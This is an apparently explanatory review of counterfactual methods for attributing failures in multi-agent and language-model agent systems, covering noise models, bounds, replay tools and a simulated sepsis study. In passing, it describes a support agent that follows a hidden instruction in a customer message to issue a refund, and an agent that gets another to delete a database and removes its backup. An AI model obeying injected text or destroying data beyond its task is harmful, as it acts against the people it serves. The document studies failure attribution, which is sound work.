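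Lally, Kazemi and Paoletti (2026) also criticize the Gumbel-max model in *Robust Counterfactual Inference in Markov Decision Processes*. In their example, a system in state 0 moves to state 0, 1 or 2 with probabilities 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3, and it is observed moving to state 1. If it had started in state 1 instead, its probabilities before accounting for that observation would be 0.4 for moving to state 0 and 0.6 for moving to state 2. States 0 and 2 were equally likely in the observed step and neither occurred, so Lally and colleagues argue that the observation should not change these two probabilities. The Gumbel-max model changes them to 0.35 and 0.65.

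Noise monotonicity departs much further from that standard. The probability of moving to state 2 would be 0.75 if state 1 is in the middle of the order, 1 if state 2 is, and 0 if state 0 is.

### What happens when the order is wrong

Triantafyllou and colleagues measured the effect of assuming a wrong order in a simulation where they knew the right one. Six agents start at the same node of a graph, move up, down or straight at each of four steps, and try to finish with two agents at each of three end nodes. Their first move is random. After that, agent i moves at random with probability 0.05 × i, which ranges from 5% for agent 1 to 30% for agent 6, and otherwise follows a shared policy that directs agents away from crowded nodes. The simulator generates their actions with the order "up, down, straight".

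From 500 failed runs, the researchers selected the 854 alternative actions that would have led to success with probability at least 0.75. They calculated each action's correct agent-specific effects for 31 combinations of effect agents, then estimated them again with errors in the model.

One test used the wrong probabilities of random movement. The estimates remained fairly accurate when these probabilities were off by up to 0.05, especially where the true effect was small. For agent 1, an error of that size could put the assumed probability anywhere from 0 to twice the correct one.

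In the other test, they kept the policies correct and changed the order. Some wrong orders greatly distorted the estimates, but the exact reverse of the right order changed them little. This is because, under the formula, completely reversing an order leaves every joint probability the same, so only sampling error should remain. With 100 samples for each effect, the standard error of an estimated probability can be as large as 0.05.

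More data would reduce errors in the policies but would never show which order is right. Triantafyllou and colleagues also tried other orders in the sepsis simulator, and the overall patterns persisted. An analyst could repeat the calculation with several orders in a new system too. With three actions, only three of the six possible orders need testing, because the other three are their reverses. The number of orders to test grows very quickly with the number of values.

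### Bounds over all models

Instead of choosing one model, an analyst can find the lowest and highest answers among all models that fit the probabilities. Suppose the recorded transition had probability p, and a different state or action would have led to some next state with probability q. Without further assumptions, the counterfactual probability of that next state is between

max(0, (q − (1 − p))/p) and min(1, q/p).

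For the patient, p is 0.3 and q is 0.8. Noise values that lead to survival under E have total probability 0.8, while those that do not lead to death under C have total probability 0.7. Noise values that lead to both death under C and survival under E must therefore have total probability at least 0.1, so the lower bound is 0.1/0.3, or 1/3. The upper bound is 1.

The bounds are wider when the recorded event was less likely. If p were 0.95, they would run from about 0.79 to 0.84. If p were 0.1, they would run from 0 to 1. This makes the bounds less useful to investigators, because many of the accidents they study were unlikely.

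An earlier general method finds such bounds by searching over every function from states and actions to next states. With ten states and two actions, there are 10²⁰ such functions. Lally and colleagues prove that in an MDP, with no hidden common causes, short formulas can replace this search. Without extra assumptions, their bounds match ones that Li and Pearl had derived for a more general setting.

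Lally and colleagues then narrow the bounds with two assumptions, counterfactual stability and what they call counterfactual monotonicity. The second, which differs from noise monotonicity, requires an outcome that occurred to be at least as likely in the counterfactual as in an ordinary prediction, and an outcome that was possible but did not occur to be at most as likely. For the patient, their formulas give a range from 1/3 to 0.8. They apply stability only to the transition that occurred. Applying it also to patients who survived under C, as Oberst and Sontag's definition requires, would bring the answer back to exactly 1/3.

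The two assumptions made little difference to the average width of the bounds, which fell from 0.65 to 0.55 in a grid world with a lot of randomness and stayed at about 0.14 in a sepsis simulator. Lally and colleagues take this as a sign that the assumptions are not too restrictive, but it also means that the assumptions leave most of the uncertainty in place.

Even wide bounds can show which action is better. In an example from Lally and colleagues, two actions can each lead to states with rewards of 0, 2 and 1. The probabilities of these states are 0.1, 0.5 and 0.4 under the first action, and 0.08, 0.1 and 0.82 under the second. In advance, the first action is better, with an average reward of 1.4 compared with 1.02. But suppose someone took the first action and got 0. The probability that the second would also have given 0 is at most 0.08/0.1 = 0.8. The second action was therefore the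 better choice in hindsight under every model consistent with these probabilities, because it had at least a 20% chance of giving a higher reward and could not have given a lower one.

Lally and colleagues use the bounds to find counterfactual policies with the best worst-case reward. Across 100 recorded runs in the sepsis simulator, the average worst-case value was 1,660 for their policies and −85 for policies based on the Gumbel-max model. In the more random grid world, the figures were −81 and −230. This comparison favours their policies because only theirs are optimised for the worst case. In one sepsis run that had ended in catastrophe, the Gumbel-max policy did better on average.

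They also checked whether each method could predict the average reward of a new policy from runs under an old one. Their bounds contained the true value, and the Gumbel-max estimate was close to it. But this test cannot show which model of the noise is right, because all models that fit the probabilities give the same average reward over enough runs.

Uncertainty also builds up over time. If a patient had to survive three steps, each with a probability between 1/3 and 1, the probability of surviving all three would be between about 4% and 100%.

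### When the record stops being informative

As a counterfactual run moves away from the recorded one, the record can stop providing any information about it. Kazemi, Lally and colleagues (2024) prove in *Counterfactual Influence in Markov Decision Processes* that this happens in the Gumbel-max model whenever the recorded step and the counterfactual step have no possible next state in common. Each next state has its own noise, and the record provides information only about the noise of states that could have come next in the real run. If none of those states can come next in the counterfactual run, the counterfactual probabilities are the same as in an ordinary prediction.

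Under noise monotonicity, a single noise variable applies to every possible transition at a given step, so the record remains informative. If the noise in the recorded step was low, the counterfactual outcome is also low in the order, even among states that the real system could not have reached. Whether this is an advantage depends on whether the order is meaningful across such different states. In both models, the first and third worlds of an agent-specific effect still share their noise with each other after both have diverged from the record.

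Kazemi and colleagues deal with the problem by limiting how far a counterfactual may depart from what happened. Their weakest useful limit requires the record to be informative at least once within every k steps, so a smaller k keeps the counterfactual closer to the record. In one test, an agent crossing a grid had entered a dangerous state at step 3. No counterfactual policy improved on this outcome for k up to 6, but the agent could reach its goal when k was 7 or more.

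In a sepsis run that ended badly, improving the outcome also required a loose limit, because the outcome depended heavily on the first few treatments. For a run that was merely suboptimal, k = 3 was enough to find the best policy. In these tests, then, the record was least useful for the runs that most needed improvement.

### Splits made of intervals

Triantafyllou and colleagues suggest using bounds in their decomposition when noise monotonicity is doubtful, but the parts may then no longer sum to the total. In the trolley example, this can happen because a third model, with independent noise for the two buttons, puts the trolley on a different track half the time.

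| Noise for the two buttons | Total effect | Total agent-specific effect | Reverse state-specific effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Independent | 0 | +5 | +5 |
| Reversed | 0 | +10 | +10 |
| Range over all models | 0 | 0 to +10 | 0 to +10 |

The theorem holds in every row that describes a single model, because the last two effects are always equal and cancel. The two ranges do not show this equality, so subtracting one from the other gives −10 to +10 for a total effect that is exactly 0.

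An analyst can avoid this by reporting complete splits from several models, each of which adds up, or by directly bounding the comparison of interest, such as the difference between two agents' scores. The same applies to Shapley values, which add up within each model. One agent's highest score and another's may come from different models, so their ranges may overlap even if the first agent scores higher in every model.

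Bounds on a split are also harder to calculate than bounds on a total effect. Lally and colleagues' formulas cover one counterfactual run at a time, which is enough for the total effect. For an outcome more than two steps after the action, an agent-specific effect depends on how the first and third worlds vary together under the same noise, and separate bounds on the two worlds do not determine this. The states' scores are also hard to bound because each is a share of the variance multiplied by the reverse state-specific effect, and both can change from model to model.

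## Estimating the effects by re-running the agents

Triantafyllou and colleagues estimate agent-specific effects by simulation. Their algorithm draws noise that fits the recorded run, re-runs the agents after the alternative action, and inserts the effect agents' new actions into the original run. This is straightforward in a simulator, but with language-model agents it is hard to keep the noise the same between runs, and several recent tools for re-running such agents include no attempt to do so.

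### The sampling algorithm

The algorithm needs a structural causal model, the factual trajectory τ, the alternative action a, the set of effect agents, and a number of samples H. For each sample, it goes through four steps:

1. Draw a value for every noise variable from its distribution given τ.
2. Set the action to a and run the equations with these noise values. This produces the first world.
3. List an action for every agent at every later step. Effect agents get the actions they took in step 2, and all other agents get their recorded actions.
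4. Run the equations again with the same noise, the original action, and the listed actions. This produces the third world. Note the outcome.

After H samples, the algorithm averages the outcomes and subtracts the recorded one.

Only step 1 is random, and it is easy under noise monotonicity. If a treatment leaves patients stable when U is below 0.7, and the recorded patient was stable, the algorithm draws U uniformly between 0 and 0.7. The noise variables are independent, so the algorithm can draw each one separately instead of generating whole runs until one matches the record. If 20 recorded transitions each had probability 0.5, only about one whole run in a million would match.

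In the trolley example, suppose the operator pressed red, the trolley went left, and the robot stepped right. Step 1 draws a noise value that sends the trolley left after red. Under noise monotonicity, the same value sends it left after green too, so in step 2 the robot again steps right. Step 4 puts that action into the red run, where the robot is safe. Every sample gives 0 damage, so the estimated robot-specific effect is 0.

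Triantafyllou and colleagues prove that the estimate is unbiased (correct on average) under two conditions. The model must reproduce the probabilities of the real states and actions, and both the model and the real system must be noise-monotonic with the same order for each variable. Increasing the number of samples from 100 to 400 halves the sampling error but doesn't reduce the error caused by using a wrong order.

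For the total counterfactual effect, the algorithm can stop after step 2 and use the outcome of the first world. The path-specific effect that Triantafyllou and colleagues use for comparison also takes one run per sample. In that run, the action is a, the non-effect agents repeat their recorded actions, and the effect agents respond to what happens during the run.

### What it costs

The agents make decisions only in step 2, so running them once per noise sample is enough for every set of effect agents. The path-specific effect, however, requires running the effect agents again for each set, because the situation they respond to depends on the set.

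This saves a lot of time when one of the agents is a language model. Triantafyllou and colleagues report that the language-model planner in the gridworld took more than 90% of the time needed to sample a run. In the printed run where actor 2 takes the green object, the actors move at fifteen steps, but the planner gives instructions at only three.

Scoring individual states takes more computation. To find how much uncertainty remains at a given state, the method draws the noise that comes before it, then redraws all the later noise many times and measures how much the difference between the two outcomes varies. With 100 draws of the earlier noise and 20 redraws of the later noise for each, a single state takes 2,000 runs of the agents.

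Triantafyllou and colleagues also calculated the exact effects in the gridworld, which fell within the standard errors of their estimates. This confirms that the sampling works, but it does not test noise monotonicity, because they built the environment to satisfy that assumption.

### Random numbers inside a language model

Another difficulty is that most language-model agents choose their words partly at random, and those random choices are the agent's noise. This didn't arise in the gridworld, where only the penalties were random and the planner always gave the same reply to the same prompt.

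Suppose a reviewer agent approves half of all requests at random, regardless of their wording. It approved one request, and harm followed (Y = 1). To estimate whether different wording would have prevented the harm, an investigator re-runs the reviewer on a reworded request. If the re-run uses the same noise, the reviewer approves again, so the effect is 0. If it uses fresh noise, the reviewer refuses half the time, so the estimated effect is −0.5, and the investigator would wrongly conclude that the wording affected the decision.

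A language model writes one token, a word or part of a word, at a time. The network gives each possible token a probability, and a sampler uses random numbers to pick one. *Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models* (Chatzi, Corvelo Benz and colleagues, 2024) uses a Gumbel-max model as the sampler, with separate noise for every possible token. To replay the noise, the method saves the state of the random-number generator at each token and regenerates the values from it, which takes far less memory than storing a noise value for every token in the vocabulary.

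An investigator who edits the start of a reply and has the model continue it needs the saved states of the random number generator to give each later token its original noise. If the investigator edits the first 30 tokens and restarts from the original seed instead, token 31 gets the random numbers that token 1 had originally.

Chatzi and colleagues tested this on 2,000 questions from a chat dataset, changing one token in each answer at two different places. The continuations were closer to the original text with the recorded noise than with fresh noise, but they could still diverge after a trivial edit. In one story, the edit only changed the captain's name from Lyra to Maeve. The next sentence stayed the same, but the original version ends with Lyra having lost everyone she loved, while the edited version ends with Maeve reunited with her lost love.

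They also used shared noise to separate a direct effect from a total one. A Llama model wrote census records for 114 fictional people, listing sex before occupation and income. Chatzi and colleagues then changed each person's sex. They measured the direct effect on income by keeping the attributes listed between sex and income, and the total effect by letting the model rewrite those attributes. In both cases, most men's incomes stayed the same or fell when they became women, and most women's stayed the same or rose when they became men. The total effect varied more from person to person. The men and women in the original records had the same median income, so comparing medians would have shown no difference.

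If two texts differ in length by even one token, noise stored by position no longer lines up. Surio, Engel and colleagues (2026), in *Same Luck, Different Choice*, address this for agents that answer questions by searching a document collection. They index the noise by turn, by line within the turn, and by position within the line, so a longer search query does not shift the noise of later turns. The outcomes of paired runs had a correlation of 0.57 with this layout and 0.29 with one seed for the whole run. The correlation was lower for decisions that mattered more, falling from 0.72 for those that barely affected the chance of success to 0.21 for those that affected it most.

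All these layouts give each text the same probability, so the right one cannot be identified from ordinary outputs, and the same is true of samplers. A common alternative to the Gumbel-max model draws one number between 0 and 1, then goes through the vocabulary adding up probabilities until the sum passes that number. This sampler satisfies noise monotonicity with respect to vocabulary order, which is unrelated to the tokens' meaning. The choice of sampler is an assumption unless the investigator knows which one the agent used and has its saved states, in which case the counterfactual text is a fact about the software.

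Most logs contain the text but not the state of the generator. *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models* (2024) describes a way to infer the noise from the text, which corresponds to step 1 of the sampling algorithm. The method assumes the original text came from a Gumbel-max sampler. For student essays, *Gumbel Machine* (2026) changes the target score in the prompt and replays the recovered noise so the new essay stays close to the original.

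### Models that run on someone else's servers

Shah notes that hosted language models still vary at temperature 0, even though a model at this setting always picks the most probable token and so should have no noise to keep fixed. Computers round the results of additions, so their order can slightly change the total, and that order can depend on how many other requests the server is processing. Some recent models do not let users set the temperature. In Shah's tests, a local model that handled one request at a time with a fixed seed gave exactly the same output when re-run.

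In a small comparison at temperature 1, reported in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026) sent a hosted model identical requests with identical seeds, and none of four repeated calls reproduced the earlier reply. On a server they controlled, all 34 calls reproduced the earlier reply.

An investigator who has to use a hosted model can at least reuse its recorded reply whenever its input is unchanged, because the same input and noise must give the same output, and make new calls only for changed inputs. This method treats an agent's random choices in different situations as independent, which Hammond and colleagues also suggest as the default for causal games. It prevents false responses to the change from agents that the change never reached, but it doesn't prevent the error with the reviewer, because the reviewer's input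 did change.

### Redrawing a step

Causal Agent Replay, which Shah released in June 2026, tests a step by keeping all earlier steps as recorded, having the same model decide that step again, and letting the run continue. It repeats this many times without holding the noise fixed and measures how much the share of bad outcomes changes. An investigator can also force a particular action, replace a tool's result, edit what the agent has seen, or switch to another model from that step on.

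Redrawing one step also redraws every later step, so the result is a total effect, and irrelevant early steps can seem to matter. Suppose a run has three steps and fails exactly when the second goes wrong, which happens 30% of the time. After a failed run, redrawing the second step lowers the failure rate from 100% to 30%. Redrawing the first step has the same effect because it also redraws the second, while redrawing the third leaves the failure rate at 100%.

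Shah chooses the latest step whose effect has a confidence interval that excludes zero. Deciding again at a later step no longer rescues the run. Applying this rule here gives the second step, and in Shah's own three-step test it gave the decisive middle step. In another example, a customer's message contains a hidden instruction to issue a full refund. A support agent looks up the order, decides to refund it, issues the refund and sends a confirmation. Under the rule, the chosen step is the decision to refund, not the later call that issued the refund.

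The rule is less informative when a failure needs two bad steps. In Shah's test of this case, the correct total of 0.91 implies that each step goes wrong with probability 0.3. Redrawing the earlier step also redraws the later one and lowers the failure rate to 9%, while redrawing only the later step lowers it to 30%. The effects are therefore 0.91 and 0.70, and the rule would select only the later step. Shah's Shapley calculation is meant for such cases.

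With shared noise, redrawing an irrelevant first step would leave the decisive second step unchanged, and the effect would be 0. Shah acknowledges that isolating a step's direct effect requires the same random numbers in both versions of the run, but he considers this difficult once the agents are reading different text and leaves it for later work. To estimate an agent-specific effect, the investigator would also have to copy some agents' new actions into the original run. The method is limited to simulated tools, because re-running real ones could issue a second refund.

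### Correcting a step, or only reading the log

Another approach replaces a step with a better one. In *CausalFlow* (Bonagiri, Borkar and colleagues, 2026), a language model proposes three small corrections to each step of a failed run. A step scores 1 if at least one correction turns the failure into a success, and 0 otherwise. Across four sets of tasks, the method repaired 555 of 1,299 failed runs, or 42.7%.

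Only the programming tasks had tests that could check the repaired result by running it. For the arithmetic, web-search and medical tasks, which account for 354 of the 555 repairs (nearly two thirds), a model predicted whether the corrected run would succeed.

The score shows that someone could have fixed the run at that step, which is useful for repair. It does not show how likely the agent was to do better, or that the original step was a mistake. For example, replacing the last step with the right answer would fix many runs that went wrong much earlier. Taking the best of three attempts can also raise the score by luck if the later steps involve chance. If re-running those steps succeeded 30% of the time regardless of the correction, at least one of three attempts would succeed 66% of the time.

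Many methods for finding the step that caused a failure do not re-run the agents. Pakhomov and Nijkamp point to AgentLocate, which defines the decisive step as the earliest one whose correction would have changed the outcome, but uses a language model to identify that step from the log. Bonagiri and colleagues cite a 2025 benchmark, Who&When, in which the best models identified the right step only 14.2% of the time from logs alone. Newer models may do better, but a log records only what happened, so a model reading it can only predict how the other agents would have responded to a different action, which is what an agent-specific effect is supposed to measure.

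### Restoring the environment exactly

Steps 2 and 4 of the sampling algorithm also need the environment's noise. With a software environment, the obvious approach is to save a snapshot just before the action and restore it for each run. Pakhomov and Nijkamp tested this with a fixed program in place of a language model, so that any difference had to come from the environment. The tools failed at random in 5% of calls in one condition and 20% in the other, and the program retried after each failure.

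They saved 24 states, restored each one into a process with the original seed, and compared its continuation with the live run's. Each restored state's hash, a short code that changes if any of the saved data changes, matched the original's.

| States, out of 24, that differed from the live run | 5% tool failures | 20% tool failures |
|---|---|---|
| Snapshot restored, original seed | 9 | 20 |
| Snapshot restored, with the position of the random stream | 0 | 0 |
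| State rebuilt by repeating all earlier steps | 0 | 0 |

The snapshots did not record how many random numbers the live run had already used. A restored run therefore restarted the random stream, and its tools failed on different calls. Reusing the original seed preserved almost nothing. With entirely unrelated random numbers, Pakhomov and Nijkamp would have expected about 45% and 84% of the states to differ, or roughly 11 and 20 of the 24.

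Two natural checks would have missed the problem. Five copies of the same snapshot always behaved identically because they all started from the same wrong position, and the final grade never changed because the program kept retrying until it succeeded. Only a comparison with the live run, or with a run rebuilt from the beginning, revealed the difference. Pakhomov and Nijkamp did not test whether a different pattern of tool failures would change what a language-model agent does, but an agent that gives up on a tool after one error would be affected.

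They also found that restoration failed in AppWorld, a simulated set of phone apps, because the program kept its databases in memory and ignored the restored files without giving an error. None of the earlier re-running methods they reviewed, including Causal Agent Replay and CausalFlow, reported how closely its restored runs matched the originals.

### Why averages tolerate what splits do not

An average total effect is the difference between two averages, each of which can be estimated from its own set of runs. Sharing noise between the runs makes the estimate more precise without changing what it estimates. Surio and colleagues prove this for their method, which uses the average difference between paired runs to train an agent. For decisions that made a noticeable difference, the estimate had the wrong sign 6.9% of the time with shared noise and 21.7% with independent noise. When they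 made the search tool unreliable, the correlation between paired runs fell to 0.36, but the estimates were still right on average.

This tolerance is limited. *Counterfactual Rollout Replay* (2026), which trains software-engineering agents on similar comparisons, reports that performance fell when tool outputs varied between replays. Averaging two alternative runs instead of using one recovered some of the loss, but it would not correct replays that consistently made one action look better than it was.

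For a single recorded run, even the total effect needs the original noise. In the pump example with the faulty gauge, replaying with a fresh gauge reading gives an average damage of 0.3 at low pressure:

| Recorded damage at high pressure | Effect of low pressure, same gauge reading | Effect of low pressure, fresh gauge reading |
|---|---|---|
| 10 (gauge correct, 90% of runs) | −10 | −9.7 |
| 2 (gauge wrong, 10% of runs) | +1 | −1.7 |
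| Average | −8.9 | −8.9 |

The average is right, but both individual effects are wrong, and one has the wrong sign.

If a replay doesn't reproduce the original noise, a split by path can be wrong even on average, because it combines an action from one run with a state from another. In the trolley example with shared noise, the robot-specific effect of pressing green is 0. A replay that gets out of step with the original sequence of random numbers in effect gives the two buttons independent noise, for which the effect is +5. Averaging more replays then brings the estimate closer to +5. The faulty replays still give the correct total effect of 0, so checking the total would not reveal the error.

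## Results from simulated sepsis treatment

Triantafyllou and colleagues ran the largest tests of their measures in a sepsis simulator, where an AI recommends treatments and a clinician may override them. In many of the failed runs they examined, changing the clinician's later decisions would have been enough to save the patient. The clinician's part of the effect shrank as the clinician trusted the AI more, although some of that pattern follows from the definitions.

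### The simulated patient and the two agents

Oberst and Sontag introduced the simulator to show how counterfactuals can help experts review a treatment policy. A patient has four vital signs (heart rate, blood pressure, oxygen and glucose), each with a few levels such as low, normal and high. One patient in five has diabetes, which makes glucose fluctuate more. In each round, doctors can give any combination of antibiotics, vasopressors and mechanical ventilation, or none of them, so they have eight options. The patient dies if at least three vital signs are abnormal at once, and goes home when all four are normal and all treatment has stopped. A run lasts up to 20 rounds.

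In the version with two agents, the AI recommends one of the eight treatments in each round, and the clinician either accepts it or replaces it with another. Triantafyllou and colleagues trained both agents with policy iteration, a standard algorithm that finds the best policy for given transition probabilities. The clinician learned from the simulator's true probabilities. For the AI, they altered these probabilities to make antibiotics more effective and vasopressors less effective, so it recommends antibiotics more often and vasopressors less often than the clinician would. In 1,000 test runs, the two policies had similar rates of bad outcomes, but patients went home earlier under the clinician's policy.

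The trust parameter sets how often the clinician accepts the AI's recommendation, from never to always. The probability of overriding is the same in every state, so the clinician is no more likely to override a bad recommendation than a good one.

This makes the clinician's response easier to interpret. If the AI had recommended something else, the clinician would have faced the same patient with the same probability of overriding and the same preferred treatment. With the same noise, the clinician would therefore have made the same decision to accept or override in that round. Changing a recommendation that the clinician overrode has no effect. Changing one that the clinician accepted changes the treatment, and the clinician responds only in later rounds, to the patient's changed condition.

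### Trust and the effect through the clinician

For *Agent-Specific Effects*, Triantafyllou and colleagues generated 100 failed runs at each level of trust. They estimated the total counterfactual effect of every alternative action in each run and kept the 9,197 actions with an effect of at least 0.8. For each of the AI's actions, they then calculated the effect that passes through the clinician, and for each of the clinician's actions, the effect that passes through the AI.

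The average clinician-specific effect fell as the clinician's trust in the AI rose, and reached zero when the clinician always accepted the AI's recommendations. The average AI-specific effect rose with trust. A path-specific effect, calculated for comparison, keeps the changed action in place and holds the same agent's later actions at their recorded values while the other agent responds. This effect had a weaker trend and remained positive for the clinician even when the clinician accepted every recommendation. It was also positive for the AI when the clinician overrode every recommendation, although the AI's later recommendations could not then affect the patient.

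The zero at complete trust follows from the definition if the model records the clinician's action as "accept" rather than as the treatment given, so it confirms only that the calculation works. The path-specific measure stays positive because it includes the effect of the changed treatment itself.

At an intermediate trust level of 0.6, close to 40% of the selected AI actions had a clinician-specific effect above 0.75. In those cases, the patient would probably still have survived under the AI's original recommendation if the clinician had later made the decisions they would have made after the alternative. An investigator who saw only the total effect might have concluded that the original recommendation was fatal.

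But the treatment itself may still have mattered a lot when the clinician-specific effect is large, because the better treatment might also have saved the patient if the clinician's decisions had stayed as recorded.

Triantafyllou and colleagues suggest that the clinician-specific effect could reveal how much a clinician trusts an AI. This seems roundabout, because their algorithm needs the clinician's policy as an input, and in this simulator the policy includes the trust parameter. Anyone with the records could also count how often the clinician overrides the AI.

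### Scores for agents and states

The later study uses the same two agents and a new set of 600 failed runs. Triantafyllou and colleagues again kept only alternative actions with a total effect of at least 0.8, which left 8,728. Among these actions, the agents' separate effects differed from their joint effect by up to 95%. As trust rose, the clinician's average Shapley score fell to zero and the AI's rose until it accounted for all of the agents' part of the total effect, though the definitions again guarantee these final values.

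Each round offers 15 alternative actions, with seven other recommendations from the AI and eight other responses from the clinician. The selected actions average between 14 and 15 per run, but they provide less evidence than that number suggests because many are likely to be near-duplicates. For example, the patient would have received the same treatment whether the clinician had accepted an AI recommendation of vasopressors or had overridden the AI to give them.

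For the states' scores, the study used only 437 actions, about 5% of the total. Each was taken 4 to 10 rounds before the end of the run, and had a reverse state-specific effect of at least 0.1 in size and a variance of at least 0.01. Triantafyllou and colleagues used the Gini coefficient to measure how unevenly the scores were spread. It is 0 when all states score the same and approaches 1 when one state has the entire score. In most runs, a few states had most of the score, whatever the length of the run.

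They conclude that an investigator would need to infer only a few key states to estimate the reverse state-specific effect accurately. This is useful if those states come early. However, the outcome is the patient's final state, which also receives a score. A high score there would mean only that the patient's survival remained uncertain until the end. The Gini coefficient does not distinguish between these cases because it ignores the order of the states. Its maximum also depends on the number of states. If one state has the entire score, the coefficient is 0.75 with four states and 0.9 with ten.

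### One failed treatment

The 82% case comes from this simulator. At step 10, the AI recommended antibiotics with ventilation, the clinician accepted, and the patient later died. The alternative was to override the AI and give antibiotics with vasopressors. The AI's training had made vasopressors seem less effective than they are, which may be why it did not recommend them.

The split compares three versions of the run:

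| Treatment at step 10 | Later actions of both agents | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| Antibiotics and ventilation | As recorded | 0 |
| Antibiotics and ventilation | As they would have been after vasopressors | 0.374 |
| Antibiotics and vasopressors | As they would have been after vasopressors | 0.82 |

Changing only the later actions raises the chance of success by 0.374, which is the total agent-specific effect. Also changing the treatment at step 10 adds another 0.446, which is the effect through the patient's state. The AI's later recommendations account for more of the agent-specific effect than the clinician's own later decisions. Triantafyllou and colleagues would assign the clinician 73.5% of the blame, which implies that about 0.217 of the agent-specific effect comes from the AI and 0.157 from the clinician.

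The split does not use the fourth combination, in which the patient receives vasopressors at step 10 but both agents then act as recorded. If the chance of success in that combination were also 0.446, the order of the two changes would not matter. If it were 0.7, starting with the treatment would attribute 0.7 to the patient's state and only 0.12 to the agents. The share of the effect attributed to the agents' responses could therefore fall from 46% to 15% for the same case.

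In *Agent-Specific Effects*, success means that the patient would have avoided death at the step when they actually died, and the later study follows that setup closely. Because death requires three abnormal vital signs, a patient with two would count as a success even if they died in the next round. The 82% is therefore best read as the chance of surviving past that step rather than recovering.

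### How far the evidence goes

Random sampling error is probably a small problem. Triantafyllou and colleagues repeated the later study's calculations with ten random seeds, and the estimates barely changed apart from a few outliers. However, because actions were selected by their estimated effects, their true effects are slightly smaller on average than the estimates. With 100 samples, for example, an action with a true effect of 0.75 would have an estimated effect of at least 0.8 about 15% of the time.

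Using a threshold of 0.8 avoids calculating percentage shares from a total close to zero. But it also limits the results to actions that would very probably have prevented a death. The results therefore do not show how often other agents' responses matter in general, and they leave out every action whose effects cancel.

*Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions* (Mahale, 2026) gives an example of what this kind of selection can miss. An AI system retrieves a value of 0 or 1, and a tool call then copies it with probability 0.9 or reverses it with probability 0.1. The outcome is the average of the retrieved value and the tool's value. In a run where the tool reverses the value, the outcome is 0.5 whatever the system retrieves, so changing the retrieved value has a total effect of zero. But if we hold the tool's value fixed, the same change moves the outcome by 0.5.

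The causal model is a larger source of uncertainty, because both studies assume noise monotonicity with a chosen order for each variable's values. Each study repeated its analysis with five other randomly chosen sets of orders and found similar trends. This is reassuring about the averages, but it is a limited test of the assumption because all the alternatives are also noise-monotonic. Five sets are also a small sample, since the clinician's nine actions alone can be ordered in 362,880 ways.

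For a single run, the order can change whether the clinician would have overridden the AI. Suppose the trust level is 0.5, and the clinician prefers ventilation for the patient's actual condition and vasopressors for the counterfactual one. If "accept" comes first, a clinician who overrode the AI in the actual run would also have overridden it in the counterfactual run. If "accept" comes between ventilation and vasopressors, the same clinician would have accepted. Both orders give an override rate of 50% in each condition, so we cannot tell from the records which is right.

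The simulator also gives the analyst complete information, which hospital records would not. Oberst and Sontag used it to show what can go wrong when information is missing. They generated 1,000 runs, hid the patients' glucose levels and diabetes status, and estimated the transition probabilities from the remaining data. A new treatment policy based on those estimates seemed better than the original policy but was much worse.

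In 10% of the runs, a patient died who, according to the counterfactual analysis, would most likely have lived under the new policy. For one such patient, the new policy stopped treatment while glucose was dangerously low, yet the patient went home in all five counterfactual runs. The model had no access to glucose and had learned that patients usually recover when the other three vital signs are normal. Dividing an effect between agents and environment with such a model would give parts that sum exactly to the total effect but are wrong.

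Even complete records leave some uncertainty if there are too few of them. In an October 2026 paper, Lally and colleagues estimated transition probabilities, including those for a sepsis model, from 100,000 simulated runs. They calculated how much improvement they could guarantee by changing a given number of actions. For sepsis, the guaranteed improvement was slightly smaller than with the exact probabilities, because the model has many states and some transitions have a probability of only about 1 in 10,000. They did not divide the effects between agents and environment.

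A study of real clinicians would also need a model of how they make decisions. The simulated clinician's trust in the AI stays constant, whereas a real clinician might lose trust after a few bad recommendations, or override the AI mainly when it seems wrong. In that case, the clinician could respond immediately to a changed recommendation, a route this simulator lacks.

The main argument that agent-specific effects measure the right thing is that they match the intuition that a clinician who always accepts should carry no effect and one who intervenes more should carry more. Triantafyllou and colleagues relied on their own intuitions and did not ask clinicians or anyone else to judge the cases. They call for more empirical studies, and for checks that explanations based on these effects agree with human intuitions and norms before anyone uses them in practice.

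No known work has applied these measures to real patient records or studied them with human subjects. In related work on AI agents, Mahale published a detailed plan for comparing causal effects with what monitoring tools record in a live system, but could not run the experiment because no suitable system was available.

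## What the split shows about a harm another agent carried out

When one agent advises, orders or misleads a second agent that then causes the harm, the split can show whether the first agent's action made a difference and whether that difference depended on the second agent's response. The split does not determine how much blame the first agent deserves, because blame also depends on what the agents knew and intended, which can differ between cases with identical splits.

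### Acting through another agent

Suppose agent A tells agent B to delete a database, B deletes it, and the data disappear (Y = 1). The alternative is that A does nothing. In the last two rows below, A's action also removes the only backup, which would otherwise have preserved the data.

| | Total effect | Effect through B's response | Effect with B's action held fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| B deletes only when told | −1 | −1 | 0 |
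| B would have deleted anyway | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B deletes only when told; A removes the backup | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| B would have deleted anyway; A removes the backup | −1 | 0 | −1 |

In the third row, as in the first, the theorem attributes the whole effect to B's response. But A also mattered apart from that response, because leaving the backup alone would have saved the data even if B had still deleted the database. To conclude that A mattered only through B, an investigator must also check that the state-specific effect is zero. The gridworld planner meets this condition, because its order has no effect when the actors' later actions stay fixed.

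For an agent that only sends messages, this result follows from the model without any calculation. The calculation shows how large the effect is and, if there are several recipients, which of them it passed through. The sender's message still caused the effect, even when all of it passes through other agents.

Whether B would have acted anyway is often a matter of probability. Suppose B deletes the database 90% of the time when A tells it to and 30% of the time when A doesn't. In this run, A told B to delete it, and B did. Under noise monotonicity, the chance that B would have deleted it anyway is 0.3/0.9, or 1/3, so the effect of A's silence is −2/3. Without that assumption, the chance is between 22% and 33%. This range is narrow, but computing it requires knowing how often B deletes the database without the instruction, which the record of this run doesn't show.

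### The 73.5% figure

Triantafyllou and colleagues propose adding the split to existing methods of attributing blame. Those methods first identify which actions, if changed, would probably have prevented the failure, then assess how far each agent could or should have predicted the consequences of acting differently.

In the failed sepsis treatment, the clinician could be expected to predict how vasopressors would affect the patient, but perhaps not how the AI would respond, especially if this version of the AI was new to them. Triantafyllou and colleagues therefore exclude the part of the effect that runs through the AI. The remaining 73.5% runs through the patient's state and the clinician's own later decisions, and they assign the clinician that share of the total blame for the action.

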